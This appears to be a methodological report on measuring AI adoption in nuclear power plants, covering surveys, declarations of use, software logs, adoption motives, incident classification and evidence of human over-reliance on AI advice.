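| Nuclearn is deployed in 60+ reactors | Licensed, perhaps installed | Number of sites and users |
| Nuclearn has 65+ US partners | Licensed | Number of operating plants |
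| Southern Nuclear has 850+ active Copilot users | Used, but perhaps not weekly | Total staff, meaning of "active" |
| ScottMadden tracks 60+ deployments, most in active use | Used, at some sites | Number of sites, frequency of use |

The deployments ScottMadden counts come from more than ten operators, perhaps half of the companies that run American reactors. The consultancy counts tools rather than plants, so a few companies could account for much of the total. None of the claims includes the share of plants where staff use AI every week or the share where they depend on it.

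### How the definition changes the answer

The same problem affects figures for the whole American economy. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of businesses use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53 percent of employees use it at work.

Both can be right, because one survey counts firms and the other counts people. A town might have four firms, one with 90 employees, 60 of whom use AI, and three with ten employees each and no AI. A quarter of the firms would then be using AI, compared with half of the town's 120 workers. Employees may also use tools that the person answering for the firm does not know about.

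How often someone must use AI to count as a user matters as much as the choice of unit. Gallup's 53 percent includes anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. At those rates, a plant with 700 staff would have 371 users, of whom 112 would use AI daily.

A yes-or-no question about AI use across a whole nuclear plant would soon become useless. If each of a plant's 700 employees had just a 1 percent chance of using AI in a given week, independently of the others, the chance that nobody used it would be less than one in a thousand. Nearly every site would have to answer yes, and the answer would stay the same even if use grew fiftyfold. A better question specifies a task and a period, such as "In the past seven days, did anyone use AI to decide how urgent a fault report was?" The answer can still change from year to year, and a regulator could act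 on it.

### Surveys

Plants are simple to survey. Staff list every site, find someone at each who can get the answers, ask about particular tasks, and follow up with those who do not reply. They also send an anonymous questionnaire to a sample of ordinary employees, because managers may not know how the people around them use AI. The following year they return to the same sites, so that a change in the total reflects a change in use rather than in respondents. If each of 54 sites needs three hours of calls and checking, the site survey takes about 160 hours, or one person's time for a month. Researchers and students take far more work to survey properly because nobody has a complete list of them.

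The trade association's surveys suggest that American operators will answer questions about AI. Its 2024 survey covered all 20 companies running reactors and one that was bringing a closed reactor back into service, and asked about plans to extend the life of plants and build new ones. The association has continued to run the survey, most recently as *The Future of Nuclear Power 2026 Survey* (True, 2026). Adding a page on AI would cost little, but the association helped to develop NIVA, so an independent body ought to write the questions and publish the answers.

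Idaho National Laboratory and ScottMadden completed a survey of utilities about AI in February 2026. The results feed into ScottMadden's research on AI deployments, which the consultancy offers to discuss with operators on request. A public observatory would have to publish the questionnaire, the response rate and the totals.

Dudenhoeffer's survey for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, published in April 2025, is the most detailed public survey of AI in the nuclear sector. He sent it to people active in bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Institute for Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The respondents included regulators, plant operators, researchers and suppliers, and many worked in security, especially cybersecurity. Dudenhoeffer calls the result a snapshot from "a small sampling of the nuclear sector".

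About half of the respondents said their organisation had some internal structure for handling AI. Formal rules were still uncommon, though several regulators said they were writing guidance. Dudenhoeffer asked some of the same questions as a British government survey of 350 organisations in other industries. The nuclear respondents had less experience with AI than those in the British survey, and those not yet using it were more cautious about starting. They were most worried about data leaks, poor data and privacy, and they saw the exposure of sensitive information as the biggest barrier to adoption. Several also said they had no real need to replace existing methods.

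Such results need careful reading. For example, one of the few exact figures is that half of the nuclear respondents reported that "robotic process automation" was in use or would be in future. This software imitates a person's actions in other programs, such as copying numbers from one form to another. Much of it follows fixed rules, so the regulators would class it as conventional automation and not AI. The figure also combines present use with future plans, which are at opposite ends of the five steps.

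The large number of security specialists probably inflated the worry about leaks. Dudenhoeffer defends including them by arguing that an organisation often asks its cybersecurity staff to assess new digital technology before accepting it. This is a good reason to trust them about approved tools, but they may know much less about an engineer's private use of a chatbot, which is never submitted to them for approval.

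A large sample can still be unrepresentative. The American Nuclear Society's *Highlights from the 2025 ANS State of the Nuclear Workforce survey* (2025) reports 899 responses, but 17 percent came from retired people and 69 percent from the society's own members. An AI survey sent through the same channels would reach many people who no longer work in a plant and miss technicians who never joined a professional society.

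#### When some sites do not reply

Suppose that the observatory writes to 54 nuclear power plants, about as many as the United States has. Thirty reply, and 24 of those report using AI for a particular task. That is 80 percent of the plants that replied, but it is a good estimate for all 54 only if the plants that didn't reply use AI at a similar rate. It may be too high because enthusiasts are keener to reply, or too low because managers who are uneasy about their use of AI keep quiet.

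The observatory can avoid guessing by calculating the lowest and highest possible shares. If none of the 24 sites that did not reply uses AI for the task, the true share is the 24 reported users out of 54 sites, or 44 percent. If all of them do, it is 48 out of 54, or 89 percent. The gap between the two figures always equals the share of sites that did not reply, here 24 out of 54.

Getting more replies would therefore narrow the range. Further analysis of the 30 existing replies won't help unless it adds assumptions. If staff telephone the silent sites and 12 answer, with six saying yes, the range shrinks to between 56 and 78 percent. Public records can also help. If ten of the original 24 silent sites had already described the use in conference papers, those papers alone would have raised the lower limit from 44 to 63 percent.

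These limits account for sites that didn't answer, but not for wrong answers. If engineers at three of the six sites that answered no are using AI without their managers' knowledge, the true share could be as high as 94 percent.

### Declarations of use

A declaration of use is a statement, usually attached to a document, that AI helped to produce it. Verma and Williams want to extend the journals' rule on declarations to all nuclear work. Journals now have enough experience with the rule to judge how well it works, and the results are discouraging.

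In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, He and Bu (2025) studied 5,114 journals and found that 70 percent had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. They also searched the full text of 164,000 papers. Of the about 75,000 published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI use, or one in a thousand. AI-assisted writing increased about as much in journals with a policy as in those without.

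Actual use was far more common. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They used word frequencies from before chatbots became popular to project how often each word should have appeared in 2024, then looked for words that appeared much more often than projected, such as "delves". From the excess, they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of that year's abstracts. The true figure could be higher, because some authors remove the telltale words or use models that avoid them.

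The two studies cover different sets of papers, so dividing one figure by the other gives only a rough estimate of the share of AI use that authors declare. That estimate is below 1 percent. Even if authors declared only half of their use, the estimate would be too low by a factor of more than 60.

Some authors who did not declare AI use in their papers were not concealing it. Some publishers, including Springer Nature, do not require authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing, and word counts cannot distinguish an abstract polished with AI from one invented by it. Some authors may also have told the editor on an unpublished form. Whatever the reason, an observatory that relied on published declarations would be badly misled about how widely AI is used.

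Low declaration rates also make trends unreliable. Suppose nuclear engineers write 10,000 documents with AI every year and declare 1 percent of them. If a reminder from management raises the rate to 2 percent, declarations double from 100 to 200 even though use stays the same.

Nuclear plants may be better than journals at finding out when AI is used. Their staff are used to following written procedures and signing for their work, and employers, unlike journal editors, can inspect the computers used for it. But an engineer may fear losing her job if she admits that a chatbot drafted a safety assessment. Nobody has published a test of which effect is stronger.

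Declarations take little work for the observatory, but they take up staff time at the plant. If 500 people each write five documents a week and spend one minute on every declaration, the plant loses about 42 hours a week, or roughly one full-time job. An approved AI tool could mark each document automatically, so that staff would only have to declare their use of other tools. Plants could also limit the rule to documents that affect safety, security or safeguards.

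An auditor should check a random sample of a plant's documents to estimate how often staff declare their use of AI. If software logs show that AI contributed to 20 of 50 sampled documents, and only five of those 20 carry a declaration, the declaration rate is about 25 percent. Sixty declarations across the plant would then suggest that AI contributed to about 240 documents. That estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it is much better than reporting 60.

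Voluntary declarations are also biased towards tools that people are proud of. At a Nuclear Energy Agency workshop in March 2026, regulators from 15 countries described their own AI tools, including some for summarising documents, improving simulations and searching regulations (NEA, 2026). These examples are useful, but they include both tools in use and tools under development, and regulators would not have presented tools that their staff had abandoned.

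The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is one of the few nuclear bodies that have to declare their AI systems, because US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. Its chief data officer told FedScoop (2026) that the agency was taking "small steps" because moving too fast would set it back. An observatory's founder could start by asking other countries' regulators for similar lists. As public bodies, they would find it awkward to demand that plants declare their AI uses while refusing to declare their own.

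### Public traces

People who don't answer surveys still leave evidence of what they are doing with AI, and the observatory can search for it without anyone's permission. But most of this evidence relates to the early steps of adoption or to research that may never reach a plant.

| Trace | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing documents | A planned or actual use that affects the licence | Office tools rarely appear |
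| Scientific and conference papers | Research or a trial | Authors prefer to publish successes |
| Patents | An invention | The owner may never build it, and applications usually stay secret for 18 months |
| Job advertisements | An intention to build or run AI systems | Employers add fashionable words |
| Procurement notices | A purchase | Private companies need not publish them |

Even a brief award notice can help the observatory find out where AI is used. When the American Nuclear Society reported the award for Blue Wave's thermal-limit forecasts, it named the operators involved, Constellation and Southern Nuclear. The observatory can ask both companies about this specific use, but the report does not show how many of their reactors use the tool.

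A researcher needs perhaps a few days a month to follow such traces in one country. Much of the effort goes into removing duplicates. For example, the company announcement and the news article about Nuclearn's 60 reactors both appeared with its September 2025 funding round and almost certainly use the same company figure, so they count as one piece of evidence. The researcher also has to find out whether each use continued, because companies announce the start of a project much more often than its end.

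AI tools that employees build for themselves are the hardest to trace. ScottMadden describes building them as the cheapest and fastest of three ways utilities acquire AI. Plant engineers make simple applications, which a central team later refines. At Southern Nuclear, a safety programme lead at the Vogtle plant built an assistant that finds safety procedures. It would not have appeared as a separate purchase in any procurement notice, and outsiders know about it only because the company publicised it.

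### Software logs

Logs come closest to measuring weekly use directly. Each plant's IT staff count how many different people used an AI tool for each kind of task each week, remove the names, and send the observatory the totals. They also send the number of people who could have used the tool, so that the observatory can calculate the share who did. Setup takes work because the plant must agree on the categories, protect employees' privacy and check that the totals reveal nothing sensitive. After that, the count can run almost automatically.

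Logs from approved systems do not record AI use elsewhere. If a plant bans AI on its own computers, its logs will show no use even if engineers are using AI on their phones. Comparing the logs with an anonymous staff survey would help to reveal this. If 10 percent of staff appear in the logs but 30 percent report in the survey that they used AI that week, at least part of the difference is probably unapproved use.

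More activity does not always mean more dependence, either. ScottMadden warns that counts of licences, users and prompts can show whether people are trying a tool but not whether it is improving the business. These counts can even fall as a tool becomes part of routine work. At a plant, for example, staff write condition reports on anything from a leaking valve to cracked pavement, and a committee decides how urgent each one is. At first, 20 engineers might ask an AI assistant for advice on the reports and generate 500 prompts a week. Later, the software might sort every report automatically and send only the exceptions to the committee. The log would then show no users or prompts, even though the plant relied on the tool to screen every report.

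For automatic systems, the observatory should ask what share of the work passes through the AI before a person sees it, and what share no person ever sees. These figures do not show how much the plant relies on the AI. To measure that, the plant would have to turn the tool off for a day, under controlled conditions, and record how much of the work its staff could still complete on time.

### Estimating the uses that nobody found

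Each method will miss some uses, but the overlap between two incomplete lists can be used to estimate roughly how many uses are missing from both. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many they catch twice. The same calculation was used to estimate how many errors two reviewers had missed in a licensing document.

Suppose a survey finds 40 uses of AI, a search of regulatory filings finds 30, and 12 appear in both, making 58 different uses. The survey found 12 of the 30 uses in the filings, or 40 percent. If it also found about 40 percent of all uses, the total is about 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, which leaves about 42 that neither source found.

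With an overlap of only 12, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, and a standard calculation gives a 95 percent range of very roughly 65 to 130. Matching errors add to the uncertainty. Staff may not realise that "document search" in the survey and "maintenance support" in a filing are the same tool. Missing four of the 12 matches would raise the estimate to 150, which is another reason to give every tool a fixed identifier.

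The more serious difficulty, as with the two reviewers, is the assumption of independence. A use that appears in the filings must be no more likely than any other to appear in the survey. Secrecy violates this assumption, because a company that regards its AI system as a trade secret will leave it out of the survey and, as far as the law allows, out of public filings.

Suppose there are 200 uses, 100 open and 100 secret, and both sources can find only the open ones. The survey finds 40 of the 200, or 20 percent, and the filings find 30, or 15 percent. If the sources were independent, 3 percent of all uses, or six, would appear in both, and the formula would correctly give 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. But because both sources draw on the same 100 open uses, 12 appear in both, and the formula gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, which leaves out the secret uses.

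Dependence between the sources can also make the estimate too high. If managers leave a system out of the survey because they have already told the regulator about it, the overlap will be too small. A third source, such as job advertisements, can reveal some of these patterns, but not uses that all three sources miss.

To learn about uses of AI that neither the survey nor the filings captured, the observatory would need a few sites to let trusted auditors list every use they can find. If the auditors found 20 uses, and only eight had appeared in either source, that would suggest the two sources catch about 40 percent of all uses. The 58 uses already known from them would then imply a total of about 145. Even that figure could be too low, since the managers with the most to hide are also the ones most likely to keep auditors out.

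## Finding out why organisations adopt AI

Two plants could have identical counts of AI use and still run different risks because their managers bought the same tool for different reasons. Suppose both use software that flags suspicious regions in ultrasonic scans of pipe welds. At the first plant, managers want to find more cracks. They keep all 12 inspectors, who use the time they save to re-examine a sample of the scans the software passed, and new recruits still learn to read scans unaided. At the second, managers want to employ only six inspectors. Nobody has time to re-examine a sample, and if the software fails during a shutdown, the plant has to wait or bring in contractors.

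Those six posts may take years to disappear, so an observatory can get an early warning by asking about motives at the time of purchase. Verma and Williams call it crucial to understand why each use of AI was adopted, as well as to declare it. They point out that having fewer people in a plant reduces human error, but also reduces the improvisation that has stopped small faults from growing into accidents.

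### A short list of motives

The observatory can compare sites only if its staff sort the reasons for adopting AI into the same categories at every site. Six categories, plus "unclear", are enough to start with. The statements in the table are invented examples, and the last column gives a record that could support or contradict each one.

| Motive | Typical statement | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
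| Lower cost | "Our power is too expensive" | Whether the business case counts savings on wages |
| Staff shortage | "We can't replace the people who are retiring" | How long vacancies stay open, and whether the posts remain in the staffing plan |
| Speed | "Licensing takes too long" | Project schedules |
| Safety | "We'll catch faults earlier" | Error rates from before the purchase, with a target for afterwards |
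| Outside pressure | "The ministry expects it" | Grant conditions, presentations to investors |
| Imitation | "Everyone else has it" | Date of the decision, and whether the plant ran its own trial |

Cost is prominent in research funded by the US Energy Department. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) call the business model of American nuclear plants unsustainable because the plants rely on a much larger workforce than other energy producers. In *Barriers to adopting artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies in nuclear power*, Hall and Agarwal (2024), both members of that team, expect AI to make plants safer, more efficient and more economically viable, and consider the business case the most important area of benefit. They group the obstacles into historical, technical and business barriers,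 stakeholder readiness and user acceptance. Their remedies include easier access to plant data, a friendly regulatory environment and investment in explainable AI.

A review of barriers also helps to explain why organisations decline AI, and an observatory should record those reasons as carefully as the reasons for adoption. The 2023 report suggests that workers may distrust AI because they fear for their jobs, not because a particular tool is faulty. It also describes mixed feelings in the industry about whether the benefits justify the cost. Hall and Agarwal treat this reluctance as something to overcome, but a manager may be right to reject a tool when nobody can show that it saves money.

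Suppliers often cite a shortage of staff. According to Slashdot, Jerrold Vincent, a co-founder of the supplier Nuclearn, told IEEE Spectrum that the industry is struggling with ageing hardware and an ageing workforce and needs machine intelligence to survive. But his co-founder Brad Fox called staffing at many sites "bloated" in an interview with Appleyard in *Working smarter in nuclear*. Fox said that early designers imagined plants with 300 or 400 people, whereas many sites now employ 700 to 800 or more per reactor.

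A plant can have both motives if it has too few engineers and gives them too much paperwork. The two still lead to different staffing plans. Asking a manager, "If three qualified people applied tomorrow, would you hire them?" helps to tell the motives apart, because a manager with a shortage would say yes.

The Energy Department presented speed as a goal of adopting AI at an IAEA symposium in Vienna on 3 December 2025. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that Rian Bahran, the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, wanted AI to accelerate licensing and cut design times by "multiple factors". Outside pressure is also a plausible reason for adoption. Vincent's other explanation for AI's rapid adoption was that technology companies want a nuclear revival to power their data centres.

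Imitation is the hardest motive to establish, since few managers would admit to it, and timing alone is weak evidence of it. Most American operators accepted an offer of AI in the same year, which could reflect imitation or the fact that NIVA became available to all of them that year.

### Interviewing several levels of one organisation

A chief executive will mostly repeat the reasons she gives in public. The observatory should therefore speak separately to at least five people in each organisation: the executive who approved the purchase, the person who controls the budget, the manager of the affected team, someone who uses the tool, and a workers' representative. Ten organisations would require about 50 interviews. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling planned the same number for each country in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, their proposal for a two-year comparison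 of the United States, South Korea and Germany.

They planned to find interviewees through public records and then ask them for further names. Asking for names is a good way to reach people whom official documents leave out, but interviewees tend to suggest colleagues who think as they do. The observatory should therefore pick at least some of the tool's users at random from a staff list.

Questions about specific events and choices work better than "Why did you adopt AI?", which invites a slogan. Interviewers can ask "What problem were you dealing with in the month before you bought the tool?" or "What result would make you cancel the contract?" The most revealing question may be "If the tool saves each inspector a day a week, what happens to that day?" An executive who expects fewer inspectors and a team manager who expects more inspections may not know that they have different plans for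 the same software.

The choice of interviewees limits what their answers can show. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) gathered the views of 15 experts on what one US government office, the Office of International Nuclear Security, should do with AI. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) published the study in May 2026. The experts' backgrounds ranged from cyber security to transport and insider threats, but all of them came from national laboratories. People who are asked what role an office should play are also unlikely to say it should have none. The experts' advice may serve that office well, but it is not evidence of why plant operators buy AI.

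Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) draws on extensive discussions with utilities about the technology they had installed and the obstacles they faced, including regulation, cybersecurity, limited resources and workplace culture. An observatory could ask for discussions like these to include a few questions about why utilities adopted the technology.

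### Coding the answers and measuring agreement

Two readers should code the transcripts independently, marking every motive they find in each passage. Suppose they check 100 passages for the cost motive. They each mark 20, including 12 that both mark. Both leave 72 unmarked, so they agree on 84 of the 100.

Much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Two people who each marked 20 passages at random would agree on about 68, mostly because both would leave the same passages blank. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which here gives (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

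If the agreement score between readers is 0.5, the observatory shouldn't report that cost motives have risen from 20 to 25 percent of passages, because a change of reader could produce the same shift. Low agreement usually comes from a loose definition. For example, one reader may code "doing more with the same team" as cost and the other as staff shortage. The two readers should discuss such cases, rewrite the definition and test it on a fresh batch of passages.

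Discussion alone can be enough to settle ambiguous cases in a single study. *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, used it when choosing which papers to include. An observatory also has to measure how far its readers agree before they discuss the cases, because other readers will apply the same definitions in five years.

### Checking the reasons against documents, year after year

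Budgets and staffing plans are useful because managers have to act on them. If a company describes a tool as a safety measure but its business case depends on cutting four posts, the observatory should record both facts. Utilities whose electricity prices need a public authority's approval may also have to justify large purchases in filings, and listed companies describe expected savings to investors.

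These documents have their own biases. A manager seeking approval for a purchase will emphasise whatever the finance department rewards, so a plant that wants a tool for safety may still promise savings. The absence of savings is also weak evidence of motive. Walker and colleagues note that credible figures on savings from AI that monitors equipment are hard to collect, because the benefits may arrive months or years later.

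Staff should repeat the interviews every year or two and keep the old entries, since attitudes change. In 2012 and again in 2022, Hall and a colleague, Joe, surveyed utilities, suppliers and researchers about modernising control rooms, according to the 2023 report. Concern about regulatory approval was the leading barrier in 2012, but by 2022 it had fallen by 30 percent and was among the lowest, while concern about cost had increased. Some of that change could reflect a different mix of respondents, so staff should return to the same organisations for the interviews, as for the site survey.

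Practice can also drift while the official motive stays the same. Walker and colleagues use a model from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in which managers push for lower cost and workers for less effort, and together these pressures move work towards the limit of what is safe. Managers at the first plant in the opening example might really want more thorough inspections. But if an inspector leaves and the software seems to work well enough, they might not fill the post. After three such departures, the plant would have nine inspectors and no time for the sample, even though no one had decided to replace people with software.

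### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Some reasons for adopting AI never come up in interviews because everyone in an industry takes them for granted. Sheila Jasanoff, who later co-founded the genome editing observatory, and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. Hendriks and colleagues quote Jasanoff's 2015 definition, which requires such a vision to be "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed".

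Nuclear power was the original case. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) found that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed containment. In South Korea, the dominant picture was "atoms for development". The two countries responded very differently to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the anti-nuclear movement.

According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision, however boldly stated, becomes an imaginary only if other people come to share it and start working to make it real. Companies and expert bodies can hold imaginaries as well as nations.

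To find one, researchers usually begin with speeches, policy reports and hearings. Jasanoff and colleagues planned to search these for recurring themes, such as what the nation needs, who is ahead, which past to abandon, and who wins or loses. They would then interview the people involved, attend public events and follow the media. *Methodological Pointers*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, warns that official texts favour the imagination of elites, and recommends studying controversies to learn what less powerful people want. It also recommends comparing countries, because it is hard to notice an assumption that everyone in your own country shares.

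The Vienna symposium is good material for this method. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke of a "structural alliance" in which nuclear energy powers AI and AI improves nuclear energy. Bahran described a "virtuous cycle" between the two and a goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. According to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, its head, Alexey Likhachev, presented AI as a key factor in technological progress. IAEA's *International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy* gives the event's main aims as using nuclear energy to power data centres and using AI for "innovation and efficiencies" in the industry.

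All of them pictured AI and nuclear energy growing together, but a meeting called to promote cooperation between the two attracts people who already favour it. A researcher would also need to hear from maintenance crews, trade unions and people living near the plants before concluding that this view is widely shared.

### Does the industry want plants without people?

Verma and Williams claim that a vision of plants where humans have no safety role "almost certainly" drives the adoption of AI, but they cite no source for this. They do mention elsewhere research on running reactors with few or no operators, including a study of autonomous control for emergencies in small reactors.

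The best evidence for the claim is one of Bahran's slides, which gave a figure of less than five percent "human intervention during normal operations" for future plants. Heidy Khlaaf, co-author of the critical report on AI-written licensing documents, told 404 Media that this and the plans for AI-generated safety analysis showed a concerted effort to move away from human control. The complaints from Walker's team and from Fox about the size of the workforce point in the same direction. In China, the plan known as ADANES is for AI to control reactors from design to decommissioning, as described by Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*

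The slide's meaning depends on what the five percent is a share of. Operators of a reactor at steady full power already make few manual adjustments, so a count of control actions might be low today. A fall to five percent of current working hours, however, would be a radical change. The figure also leaves out emergencies, when people's judgement may matter most, but this is only partly reassuring. Operators who seldom intervene get little practice, and Khlaaf's co-author Sofia Guerra, who attended the talk, worries that people will lose the know-how to act when they have to.

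There is also good evidence against the claim. In the same talk, Bahran said that AI design tools would work with "humans in the loop" and AI monitoring would recommend actions to increase safety margins. Vincent told Appleyard that his company's software supports human judgement and does not replace it. Fox said the excess staff were in documentation and compliance, not in safety or operations. Suppliers have an obvious reason to say this to customers whose jobs are at stake, but their description fits the assistants now in use, which mostly handle documents. Walker's team also designed its maintenance tool so that people vet its recommendations before acting on them.

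Fox's distinction is not entirely reliable, because some of the paperwork is safety work, as critics of AI-written licensing documents argue. A plant could cut its documentation staff, change nothing in its control room and still lose people who would have noticed a mistake.

On this evidence, many people in the industry want plants with fewer staff, and some officials want reactors that rarely need human intervention. The evidence does not show a general wish to remove people from safety roles, so "almost certainly" is too strong. The claim is more plausible for new designs than for existing plants. The number of operators that developers propose in licence applications would be a better test than speeches, because developers have to defend that number to a regulator.

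### Writing the entry when the sources disagree

Suppose an invented plant has bought the weld-inspection software, and the observatory has three pieces of evidence.

| Source | Content | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing plan, January 2026 | Inspection posts fall from 12 to 7 by 2029; savings on wages pay for the software | Lower cost |
| Press release, March 2026 | The software will support inspectors and improve safety | Safety |
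| Interview with inspection manager, May 2026 | Three inspectors will retire by 2029; the last two advertisements drew no qualified applicants | Staff shortage |

It would be tempting to write that the company claims to want safety but really wants to save money. The evidence does not go that far. The board may insist on savings before it approves any purchase, and the manager may never have seen the plan. A fair entry would read:

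> The stated motives are safety, according to the press release, and a staff shortage, according to the inspection manager. The staffing plan is older than both statements and removes five posts, three of them through expected retirements. Lower cost is therefore probably a motive, alongside a real shortage. We found no safety target. The sources disagree, and our confidence is moderate. In 2027, we should check whether the plant has advertised the vacant posts and whether inspectors still examine a sample of unflagged scans.

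This entry is useful because the plan removes more posts than the manager's account explains. If it had removed only three, it would have matched that account, and the observatory would have had little reason apart from the line about wages to infer a cost motive. Staff should send the draft to the plant before filing it, record any reply next to the evidence, and leave any disagreement in the entry.

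### How far to trust a motive

People also revise their reasons without meaning to deceive anyone. If the software finds several cracks but saves no money, the people who bought it will probably remember wanting it for safety. Interviewing them before the results come in reduces this problem, and so does reading documents from before the purchase, though staff wrote those to win approval.

Most organisations will have several motives, so the observatory should allow more than one motive per purchase. If 30 of 50 purchases had a cost motive and 25 had a safety motive, at least five had both. Published percentages will then add up to more than 100, and a note should explain why.

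Even if we know why an organisation adopted AI, we can't reliably predict the effect on safety. A plant that buys the software to save money might become safer if it uses some of the freed hours to examine welds that inspectors previously had no time for, while a plant that buys it for safety might become complacent. Vincent told Appleyard that users report feeling "more confident that I haven't missed something". That confidence may be justified, but it may also lead them to stop looking. A regulator choosing which plant to visit should first ask whether anyone still checks the scans that the software doesn't flag, and only then ask why the plant bought it.

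## Recording failures and near misses

Knowing how many plants use an AI tool, and why they bought it, does not show whether it has misled anyone. Suppose two plants use the same assistant to search old fault reports. It finds a forgotten warning at one plant, where staff prevent a breakdown, but misses a warning at the other, where a pump fails. The plants' usage records could be identical. Verma and Williams plan a survey, interviews and workshops, but no way for engineers to report an AI tool's errors, so they might never learn about the pump failure.

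Failure reports are hard to interpret without adoption data. Suppose staff report six events involving assistant A, which 60 plants use, and two involving assistant B, which only ten use. A has more reports, but B has twice the rate, with one event for every five plants compared with one for every ten. An observatory needs both kinds of data, and it needs to know how often people made the same mistakes before they had either assistant.

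### What counts as an AI-related event

Most AI in nuclear plants only advises people, so a person will usually make the final mistake. Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant whether a noisy pump has failed before. It lists five old reports but omits a sixth, in which the same noise came shortly before a bearing seized. She postpones the repair and the pump fails. An investigator could reasonably record this as human error, and the statistics would then omit the assistant's role.

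The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property or the environment. If harm was only plausible, the OECD calls the event a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, so anyone comparing totals has to check whether they include near misses.

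"Indirectly" has no obvious limit, and an observatory needs a narrower test that two people would apply in the same way. A workable definition is:

> An AI-related event is an event or near miss that would probably have been avoided, or been less serious, if nobody had used the AI system or if its output had been correct and complete.

Staff can apply it in four steps:

1. Find out whether anyone used a system that had learned from data in the work that led to the event. If not, the event is not AI-related.
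2. Imagine people doing the same work without the system. If they would probably have avoided the event or made it milder, record it as "worse with AI".
3. If not, imagine that the system had given a correct and complete answer. If that would probably have helped, record the event as "not caught by AI".
4. If neither change would have helped, the event is not AI-related. If nobody can tell, record it as "possible" and publish those cases separately.

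| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| The assistant omits a report, and the engineer would have found it by searching the archive herself | Worse with AI |
| Weld-inspection software passes a crack that inspectors would probably have missed too | Not caught by AI |
| An engineer pastes a security plan into a public chatbot, which works normally | Worse with AI |
| The assistant correctly recommends a repair, the planner ignores it, and the pump fails | Not AI-related, but worth counting as overridden advice |
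| A reviewer finds an error in an AI draft during a routine check | Not an event, but worth counting as an error caught at review |
| A colleague happens to notice the error after staff have started work on the wrong valve | Near miss, worse with AI |
| A protection system with fixed rules shuts the reactor down by mistake | Not AI-related |

The two labels must stay separate because they support different conclusions. Software that finds 95 percent of cracks will still produce a small but steady number of "not caught by AI" events, even if it replaced inspectors who found only 85 percent. Only the "worse with AI" events suggest that a plant would have been better off without the tool. Both labels require guessing what would have happened otherwise, so two people should classify each event independently, as with the coding of motives.

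The record should also describe how the AI and the people interacted. Perset and colleagues provide a useful list from which a reporter can choose several entries. The AI may have directly caused the incident, contributed to it or failed to act, or the link may have been indirect, through over-reliance, misuse, human error or a breach of the law. Their example of over-reliance is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool. But they put over-reliance in the same category as intentional misuse and describe it as "disregarding proper oversight". A nuclear observatory should separate the two. An engineer who has to approve 60 summaries in a shift may rely on them too much without disregarding oversight, and she is unlikely to report herself under a category that also covers intentional misuse.

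### Evidence that people over-rely on AI advice

The best measurements come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated breast scans alongside a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced readers rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82 to about 46 percent. Experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it, which is a warning to any plant whose main safeguard is a senior engineer's approval.

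*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. It counted only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of these examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22 percent in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

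Neither study involved engineers or document-search assistants. A maintenance planner usually has more time than a radiologist and can look up the original report. The medical results are a reason to measure over-reliance and loss of skill among plant staff, but not to assume the effects would be as large.

### Aviation: reports to NASA instead of the regulator

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

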